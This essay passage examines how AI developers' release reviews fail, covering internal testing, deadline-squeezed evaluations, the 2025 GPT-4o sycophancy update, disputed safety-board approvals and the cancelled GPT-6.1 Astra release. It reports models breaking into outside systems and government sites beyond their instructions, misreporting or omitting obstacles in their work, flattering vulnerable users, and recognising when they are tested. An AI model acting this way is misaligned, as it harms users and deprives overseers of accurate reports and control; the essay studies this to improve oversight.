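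OpenAI gave its interpretation of the clause in the same document that announced the release. The Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified unclear rules beforehand, which seems right whichever reading is correct. A developer that decides on launch day what its trigger means can choose the reading that allows the launch. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) had already examined what the framework demands and what it only encourages or allows, and concluded that it guarantees no particular safeguards.

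### Models that only staff use

Most release gates control what customers get, so a model in internal deployment may not reach one for months. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 does cover some internal use, but patchily. Its main table lists these safeguards for models with a High rating, in addition to security controls against theft:

| Capability rated High | Before external release | For internal use |
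|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Safeguards against misuse | None |
| Cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment, if use is large-scale |
| AI self-improvement | None | None |

The last row, which covers self-improvement, is the oddest. A model rates High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. It would do much of its most consequential work inside the company, yet the table requires only security controls until it reaches the Critical level.

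Developers often test models without the safeguards that released models have. This is reasonable because if a model refuses a task, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. But a model can then be at its least restricted before it reaches any release gate, and the test environment has to contain it in place of the missing safeguards.

During cybersecurity tests in May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached systems belonging to outside organizations. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular was running the tests and attributed all four companies' incidents to the same issue. OpenAI blamed a misconfigured test environment, which had live internet access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. If so, the incidents reflect how the companies supervised a supplier more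 than four models independently breaking out. The test networks did not count as releases, so an ordinary release review would not have covered their settings.

The July break-in at Hugging Face also happened during testing, but in OpenAI's own research environment. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued in November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight, after "deliberately" leaving out or removing the protections that its public models have. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition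 and nuisance laws rather than SB 53, so the case may not clarify how far a developer's framework binds it.

Whether internal use of a model triggers a review could depend on what the model can do and what it can reach. A weak model on a closed network needs little review, but if a model has strong hacking skills, somebody needs to confirm that its network is closed. Developers produce too many experimental versions to review each one, but they could approve each test environment, including those that suppliers run, and check it again whenever its connections change.

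It is unclear how much OpenAI has changed its own reviews. In August 2026, it started rewriting the Preparedness Framework and asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). A month later, two people briefed on the matter told Reuters that the company was still working out everything its agents had done (*Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, 2026). OpenAI doesn't seem to have said publicly whether a model now needs approval before internal testing, or who could refuse it.

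## How deadlines shorten testing

Changes that go through every required review can still be released badly tested if the launch date is fixed. This usually happens because earlier work overruns and testing gets whatever time is left, not because anyone decides to test less.

### What a small delay does to testing

Suppose a company sets a launch date 12 weeks away and plans nine weeks of building and three of testing. If building overruns by two weeks, or 22%, testing loses two-thirds of its time. Each 1% overrun in building cuts testing time by 3% because the plan gives building three times as long as testing. If the plan instead has 11 weeks of building and one of testing, an overrun of one week, or about 9%, leaves no time to test.

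Shorter tests miss more. If testers find half of the remaining faults each week, the overrun in the first plan has these effects:

| Overrun in building | Weeks left for testing | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 12.5% |
| 1 week | 2 | 25% |
| 2 weeks | 1 | 50% |
| 3 weeks | 0 | 100% |

The two-week overrun quadruples the faults that reach users. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it leaves out the time needed to repair each fault and test the product again. If one round of tests takes a week, a team with one week left finds the faults only on launch day, when it must either delay the launch or release a product with known faults.

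*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a review of 102 papers, cites an estimate that 60–80% of software projects run late. It reports that time pressure is most common in testing, the last step before release. By the time anyone knows how late a project is, the earlier steps are over and can no longer be shortened. A product built in a hurry may also need more testing than planned.

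### Why a launch date makes it harder to refuse

Before a company announces a release date, a delay has few consequences beyond the wait. Afterwards, the company may have booked an event, paid for advertising and promised the product to customers, and it will have to explain the delay in public. A reviewer who asks for more time is certain to cause this disruption, but the harm the delay is meant to prevent might never have happened, and if the delay works, there will be no accident to show that the reviewer was right.

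Kuutila and colleagues describe a 19-month study of a company where fast decisions at first helped growth. Later, its decision-making board ignored valid objections because deciding quickly had become more important than deciding well. In some experiments, though, people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news and less inclined to continue a troubled software project. But participants in an experiment probably have less to lose than a manager who has already scheduled a launch event.

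Companies do sometimes abandon a release date. OpenAI canceled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety tests, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*.

### GPT-4o's week of tests

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week. The model was the first big chance to apply the company's new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter said that safety team members felt pressured to meet the May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

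OpenAI disputed that conclusion but not the timing. A member of its preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests but admitted that the schedule was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

Outside red teamers had been testing earlier versions of GPT-4o since March, but the preparedness team had only a week with the version that OpenAI meant to release. The team held rehearsals beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that they could start as soon as the model arrived.

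The team had also agreed on a fallback plan with OpenAI's leaders in April. If the tests found something alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This was sensible because the company could refuse the new version without cancelling the launch. But the plan depended on testers finding the problem within the week and on someone having time to think about the results. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that its time to analyze them would be limited too.

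The GPT-4o case is better evidence that the process was rushed than that the release was unsafe, because employees had expected the model to pass and the Post did not report that the tests had missed a serious danger.

### The o3 report

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its models. The article relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to a summary titled *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had days for o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the change "reckless".

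The Financial Times's sources also criticized what OpenAI tested. The company ran some tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is complete. It had also promised to test for misuse by fine-tuning its models, which means training them further to bring out dangerous abilities. It had done this only with older, weaker models.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said that no standard required fine-tuning and that it was open about its methods. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

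The contrast between six months and a few days probably exaggerates the change, because some testers of o3 had longer. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models can carry out long tasks on their own, said it had worked on o3 and the smaller o4-mini for three weeks. OpenAI's system card lists 15 days, which is the same if those were working days. METR still described this as "a relatively short time", in a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It had tried the models only with simple supporting software and expected that more work would have produced higher scores. Hurried tests like this tend to understate what a model can do.

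### How long outside testers have had since then

The blogger miclchen collected published figures on how long outsiders could test models before release in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list may contain mistakes. These are some of the entries from August 2025 onwards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, and SecureBio specializes in biological risks.

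| Model | Released | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures don't show a steady decline in testing time. METR had one week for GPT-4.5 in February 2025 but received GPT-5 four weeks before its release that August. The testers were also doing different jobs, and many developers publish no figures. Still, the windows are short. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outsiders have rarely had access more than a few weeks before a launch.

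A developer's own tests can start much earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that the company tested several snapshots during training, and describes the safety evaluation as the company's most comprehensive to date. But internal tests can't replace outside testers, who are useful largely because they don't share the developer's interest in the launch date.

The UK AISI spent its three working days testing whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage, but cautioned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and that the model might behave differently when it recognized a test. When shown a real conversation and one simulated by the institute, Opus 4.6 picked out the simulation 80% of the time.

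Apollo Research ran into the same problem and could not finish its assessment. It received checkpoints of the model on January 24 and 26, and found no egregious misalignment. But the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial new experiments. Those would have taken a long time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment and said its work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic published this statement in full and released the model on February 5.

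The release may well have been reasonable, since Anthropic had other evidence, but an inconclusive outside test evidently did not delay it. If a company does not delay releases for unfinished tests, shortening the tests makes it easier for a model to pass. A blocking evaluation prevents this only if the company cannot release the model without a result.

According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), testers with one to three weeks can run public benchmarks, try basic attacks and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. They can do all of this with 20 working days or more, which is appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice.

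Giving outside testers longer access also means that the developer's staff must supervise them for longer, and it may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during those weeks, so testers who start early get more time but work on a version less like the final one. A short second round of testing on the final version would reduce this problem. For Opus 4.6, the UK AISI tested an early snapshot and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to apply to the final model.

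### What automation can speed up

OpenAI's reply about automation is partly right. Computers can run many tests at once, and AI models can now do much of the work of a human tester. In its automated audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used another Claude model to conduct and score about 2,400 simulated investigations. In two follow-up audits, it launched 20 AI investigators at a time, collected their findings, and had a model suggest 20 new directions for the next batch, repeating the process about 50 times. People could not have done this much testing in weeks.

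Other parts of testing still depend on people. Anthropic's staff read the transcripts that automated scoring had rated highest for misuse and found rare cases in which Opus 4.6 had given significant help with making explosives. Someone had to judge how much that help mattered. Trials that measure how much a model helps people with biology tasks need participants, who need time to do the tasks. Someone would also have had to design Apollo's missing experiments before they could be run.

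Testers also find some problems only after using a model for a long time. One GPT-4 tester said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's account of the Financial Times report. Faster computers might have helped testers find these sooner, but only if somebody had known what to look for.

The parts of testing that automation doesn't speed up limit how much time it can save. Suppose a full set of tests takes 15 working days, of which ten are computer runs and five are expert work on the results. If automation makes the runs ten times faster, the total falls to six days. If the company then allows only two days, the experts have one day instead of five, even though every automated test still runs.

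Automated tests may also become less informative as models improve. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, so a stronger model could hardly score higher. Its scores on Anthropic's AI research benchmarks also roughly reached the level above which Anthropic could no longer easily use them to rule out a dangerous ability to automate that research. Anthropic ruled this out mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and a survey of 16 employees. When METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR chose to process the data. Choices like these need careful thought, and a deadline leaves little time for it.

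Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it and to analyze the results. A model with harmful aims could use such a role to hide them. Anthropic thought the risk was small, partly because it had found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6. But that finding presumably relied in part on tests the model had helped to fix, so this reasoning is somewhat circular. The company warned that rushed teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

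Developers can also continue testing after the first users get access. *GPT-5.6*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 was already more intensive than for any earlier release and would continue during a preview period. This takes some pressure off the launch date, but preview users get the model before testing is finished.

### Drug reviewers and patent examiners

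AI developers don't publish data on how many faults they miss for each week of testing they lose. Two American government agencies provide better evidence of how deadlines affect people whose job is to approve things.

Since 1993 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had target dates for deciding on new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before these dates. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

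Withdrawals are rare, so these estimates are very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also challenged the data, and Carpenter's team corrected errors but stood by the conclusion. The original odds ratios are best treated as rough. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used more detailed data and again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems. Its evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may cut into discussion late in a review.

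Neither study assigned deadlines at random, so the drugs themselves could explain some of the difference. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and also cause more problems later. But if so, drugs approved after the deadline should have just as many problems, because their reviews took even longer, and the 2008 comparison group included those drugs.

The effect of time pressure on review is easier to isolate among patent examiners. The US patent office gives examiners less time per application with each promotion, and a senior examiner gets roughly half as long as a junior one for the same kind of invention. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed individual examiners through their promotions. After each one, examiners tended to scrutinize applications less and grant more of them, and the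 extra patents were of below-average quality. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points if every examiner had as much time as junior ones.

Following the same examiners over time rules out the possibility that lenient examiners just get promoted more. But promotion also changes an examiner's status and supervision, so time may not explain the whole effect. It makes sense that less time would lead to more grants, because an examiner has to find and write down reasons to reject an application, and granting it takes less work. Similarly, testers who run out of time before a model release have often found no reason to stop it.

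Both comparisons with technology companies have limits. An FDA reviewer can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, while a company can meet a launch date only by releasing something, which suggests that launch dates create more pressure to approve. But a company can often fix its software after release, and neither agency can do that with a drug or a patent.

### When time pressure does no harm

Research on software teams is more mixed. Kuutila and colleagues counted nine papers whose measurements pointed to lower quality under time pressure and three that pointed to higher quality. Chance could easily explain some of the results on both sides, and studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, so the count is less decisive. Seven papers found that pressure improved efficiency, two that it helped up to a point, and two that it hurt.

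In an experiment on manual testing, students under time pressure found fewer defects in total but more per hour. The researchers calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find 71% more defects than unhurried testers for the same total effort, although someone would have to remove duplicate reports. Adding testers can therefore make up for lost days when the work can be done in parallel. More testers wouldn't have helped Apollo much if designing new experiments was the slow part.

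Some studies found no measurable harm from tight deadlines. At one company with well-defined procedures, projects with shortened schedules did not have significantly more defects. In an experiment, students wrote test cases of about the same quality in less time. Moderate pressure may help people concentrate on important work instead of polishing minor details.

Defects seem to increase when pressure is heavier or more complicated. In projects spread over several sites, the expected number of defects was 47% higher when teams had the most tasks running at once than when they had the fewest. At a telecom company, time pressure was the root cause of 40% of defects, including 70% of those involving faulty or inefficient algorithms but only 17% of those involving missing or wrong functions. Time pressure seems to harm hard technical work most, so it may also harm the difficult parts of testing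 an AI model.

Companies can plan for delays instead of cutting testing short to make up for them. One large software company added buffer periods, in which teams stopped coding and had no set tasks. Those teams kept to their schedules better and met their release dates. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) hypothesizes that softer deadlines, which let a late feature wait for the next release, may reduce or remove the harm from time pressure. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4o when it held back some multimedia features at launch to continue its safety work. This approach is harder to use when the doubt is about the model itself, because a company can't separate the unsafe parts of a model and release the rest on time.

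## Warnings overruled and approvals misreported

More time for testing helps only if the results can change the decision. In April 2025 OpenAI launched a ChatGPT update that had made some of its testers uneasy. Insiders also allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told colleagues that safety approvals and exemptions had been granted when they had not.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people even when this was dishonest or bad for them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected examples that users reported. ChatGPT praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick". When another user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was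 proud of them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company reviewed an update. The update went through four kinds of check, including A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of users on the old one.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
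| Spot checks by expert staff | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought it felt "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects like suicide and health | No failure reported |
| A/B tests | Reactions of a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

Only OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. The company was working on tests of other misbehavior, such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop launches. It had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, already included a rule against it.

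Although the testers were uneasy, the results were good, and OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The testers gave a weak warning. None explicitly named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI does not say who made the decision or report that anyone asked for a delay. Georgetown Law's unanswered questions include what the approval process was, who was accountable and what the threshold for launch was.

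The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

The repair was fairly quick, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer of them to the fault, but it might not have revealed it sooner, because the A/B tests were already a small-scale trial and their results looked good. To find it sooner, staff would also have needed to check something other than whether users were pleased.

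### How separate improvements combined

OpenAI thinks several changes together caused the fault, though each had looked beneficial alone. During this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

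Suppose training scores an answer partly on quality and partly on user approval. An honest answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. Two separate changes each move 15% of the total weight from quality to approval.

| Changes made | Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Either one | 15% | 0.74 | 0.645 |
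| Both | 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Training still favors the honest answer by a comfortable margin after either change alone, but it favors the flattering answer after both. A team that tested the changes separately would have had no reason to reject either.

OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, so separate testing can't be the whole explanation, but that evaluation didn't measure the behavior that had changed. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and the model's training may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

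### Why measured results beat unmeasured doubts

People deciding on a launch can compare a test score with last month's, but not a tester's impression that the model is "slightly off". A failed test also gives engineers something to fix and a way to know when they have fixed it. A tester who merely dislikes how the model feels can't easily say how long to delay the launch or what should end the delay.

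The good results for GPT-4o were also weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, then tested whether users approved of it. Flattery could win approval in both training and testing, so the A/B tests were almost certain to miss it.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 updates have a serious fault in behavior. Testers feel uneasy about 30 of these and about 95 of the 950 sound ones. Of the 125 updates that make them uneasy, 30 (24%) are faulty.

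Suppose a user trial goes well for 90% of sound updates but only 20% of faulty ones. A good trial then lowers the chance of a fault from 24% to about 7%, and launching may be reasonable. But if users like faulty updates just as often as sound ones, as they might with flattery, a good trial leaves the chance at 24%. OpenAI treated its A/B results as if they could resolve the testers' doubts, but the results had little bearing on those doubts.

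Favoring measurements is often reasonable. In this example, three out of four warnings are false alarms, and a company that canceled a launch whenever an expert felt uneasy would rarely release anything. It would be more sensible to pause briefly and test the concern. OpenAI could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, then checked whether the new model gave such answers more often than the old one. Georgetown Law also points to public sets of test questions for sycophancy, including one from Anthropic. Running them would have taken little effort, though they might have missed some of the flattery because they mostly check whether a model changes its answers to match the user's stated opinions.

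Companies can also remove hard-to-measure risks from the approval process before any launch meeting. About ten days before the update, OpenAI had removed mass manipulation from the risks that its Preparedness Framework requires it to assess before release. An AI safety researcher outside the company told Fortune (2025) that such risks are difficult to evaluate before deployment and that it seemed reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service instead. Oren Etzioni, the founder of a nonprofit that fights AI-manipulated content, considered the change a mistake. The difficulty of testing for a risk is a fair reason not to rely on a test score, but the risk could still do serious harm.

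After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over behavior issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems, even if the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, an early trial for volunteers.

The promise addresses the right problem but sets no threshold, so someone must still decide how many testers have to be uneasy, and how uneasy, before their doubts outweigh good scores. In July 2025 Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

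### What the joint safety board approved

GPT-4o's testers had no formal power to stop the update. The Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft was supposed to have more authority. Four claims about how the companies treated this board have become public, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The best-documented case concerns India. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing there in 2022 without the joint board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model. It later confirmed that small tests had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand.

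A company has little reason to admit such a thing falsely, so this claim is about as solid as any in the dispute. The mistaken denial is also troubling because, even if the spokesman made it in good faith, it suggests that Microsoft could not easily look up which model its users had received and who had approved it.

It is less clear whether Microsoft's staff knowingly broke a rule. They may have seen a small trial as part of testing and thought the review was due only before a full launch. But people outside the company were using the model, and a pre-release review is meant to find problems before that happens.

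The second claim is that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the India test. It appears in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Hagey drew on insiders for her account of the events leading up to November 2023, when the directors fired Altman and reinstated him within days.

The third claim, from the same summary, is that Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. The New Yorker published its own investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in April 2026. Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report* describes the episode more broadly. It says Altman gave an assurance that a safety panel had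 approved GPT-4 itself, which turned out to be wrong when a director asked for the documents. Hagey's narrower version is more likely to be right, because Microsoft told the British government that GPT-4 went through the joint board.

The fourth claim comes from memos by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. He wrote that Altman, in a conversation with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, played down the need for safety approval of a model and cited the company's general counsel. Murati asked the general counsel, who replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster successor to GPT-4.

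That reply is good evidence that the general counsel did not remember giving such advice. It doesn't show whether Altman invented the advice, misunderstood a conversation or heard something similar from another lawyer, or whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval. A sensible rule for when approval was required might have exempted a revision of a model that the joint board had already reviewed, but then somebody should have been able to point to that rule.

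| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it |
| Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test | Alleged by insiders |
| Altman said the joint board had approved three GPT-4 enhancements when it had approved one | Alleged; a director reportedly checked |
| Altman wrongly said that OpenAI's general counsel saw no need for a safety approval | Alleged in Sutskever's memos, which reportedly quote the general counsel |

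The last three claims have appeared in several publications, but these are not independent confirmations, because much of the reporting goes back to the same few people and documents. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the New Yorker's description of staff memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever helped compile those memos. He testified under oath in October 2025, for Elon Musk's lawsuit, that most of the screenshots in his main memo had come from Murati. He also said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

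OpenAI partly answered the allegations in March 2024, when it announced that a law firm's review had traced the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about the safety of its products. The company published only a summary of the review. The review's conclusion is compatible with the allegations, since a director could stop trusting an executive over a wrong statement about approvals and still think the product was safe. None of the published evidence proves that Altman meant to deceive anyone.

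The directors were in a weak position whatever his intentions were, because they apparently learned of the joint board's decisions from the executive they were supposed to oversee. A false report of approval does more damage than no report, because a director who hears that reviewers have approved something seems to have no reason to ask more questions. Toner found the discrepancy only by checking. If the joint board had reported its decisions directly to the directors, including refusals and approvals still pending, they would not have depended on one person's account.

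### Meta's rules for chatbots

Reviewers can also approve something the company later says it never stood for. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

The document classed romantic or sensual conversations with children as acceptable. It also let the chatbots make false statements if they labeled them untrue, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on romantic conversations with children, which a spokesman called erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta did not change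 other passages that Reuters had raised.

Meta's explanation is hard to reconcile with the approvals. If the passages contradicted company policy, several departments either missed the contradiction or noticed it and signed the document anyway. They quite possibly missed it, because in a document that long each department may have read mainly the parts that concerned it, with lawyers checking for illegal content and engineers checking that the rules were clear enough to apply. But this can't fully explain why the chief ethicist, whose job presumably included asking whether the rules were right, approved it.

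The reviewers may also have made a considered choice. Writers of such rules have to say where the limit lies, and an example of what is barely acceptable will look bad when a journalist quotes it. That could justify some of the passages, but not the ones about children, which Meta itself didn't try to defend.

The document's contents had not changed between the internal approval and the removal, but outsiders had started asking about them. Reviewers could have anticipated those questions. A company could ask reviewers to record a reason for each contested example. This would make it harder to approve an example without reading it, and if the rules ever became public, it would let outsiders tell whether an example had been approved by mistake or deliberately.

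### The release that OpenAI canceled

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not go ahead with the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report, which drew on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model had become less lazy, but it had also become less honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

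These faults are related to the improvement. An AI agent must persist through obstacles to be useful for long tasks, but if it never gives up, it may ignore a limit it ought to respect. Jain described this as a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and persisting when it becomes difficult. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that she also said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe both inside the company and after release.

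The obvious difference from the GPT-4o update is that OpenAI had measured the problem.

| | GPT-4o update, 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for the fault | None | Alignment tests covered deception and overstepping |
| Evidence against release | Some testers' unease | Poor test results and researchers' concerns |
| Evidence for release | Good scores, and users liked it | More persistent at tasks |
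| Decision | Launch | Cancel |

OpenAI had also strengthened its process by then. In April 2025, the company used tests of deception mostly to track progress, but its listed safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, included a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra had passed this check before internal use, or which test it failed before release.

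Better tests may not be the only reason OpenAI held back, because the company was also under unusual pressure. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. A week before the cancellation, it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, for instance by accessing government websites without authorization. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. OpenAI would have found it hard that week to defend releasing a model known to overstep its instructions.

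The commercial cost was probably moderate too. Customers who let an agent handle their files or email don't want one that misreports its actions, so the safer decision was also better for product quality. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), so even without the October update it had a model less than a month old to sell. A company that was losing customers and whose best model was a year old would find the same decision much harder.

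The cancellation had drawbacks for OpenAI. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) points out that it came just before the company's annual developer conference and that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also considers the suspicion that OpenAI cancelled the release to advertise how powerful its models are. He thinks many AI developers' fears are sincere, and he notes signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which makes a publicity stunt less likely. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, had already told Axios in August that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

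The decision was probably genuine, but almost everything known about it comes from OpenAI. Beaumont describes a delay, while AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the company will not release the model. Both descriptions partly fit the facts, because OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. The public accounts omit the failing scores, the level the model had to reach, who made the decision, and whether anyone argued for releasing the model.

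OpenAI's next steps are hard to judge without those figures. It published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, but the shared version number does not show how closely that model was related to the canceled one. The card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on November 17. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

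That sounds like a milder form of the dishonesty that helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra. Perhaps OpenAI had reduced it to a level it considered acceptable, or perhaps the other fault had mattered more in the earlier decision. OpenAI could also have relaxed its standard between September and November. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, so its behavior in real use might be worse even if its score was unchanged.

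Comparing each model with the one before can also let misbehavior build up over successive releases. GPT-6 Astra was not a very reassuring baseline, since the UK AI Security Institute reported on the day of the cancellation that it had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. If a company accepts a 5% increase in some kind of misbehavior with each release, the rate will be 63% higher after ten releases, even though no single step looks alarming. NASA's engineers gradually came to accept damage to the shuttle's seals in the same way. OpenAI could avoid this by setting the acceptable level before it tests a model and publishing the result, even when the model fails.

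## Tying publication to approval by technical means

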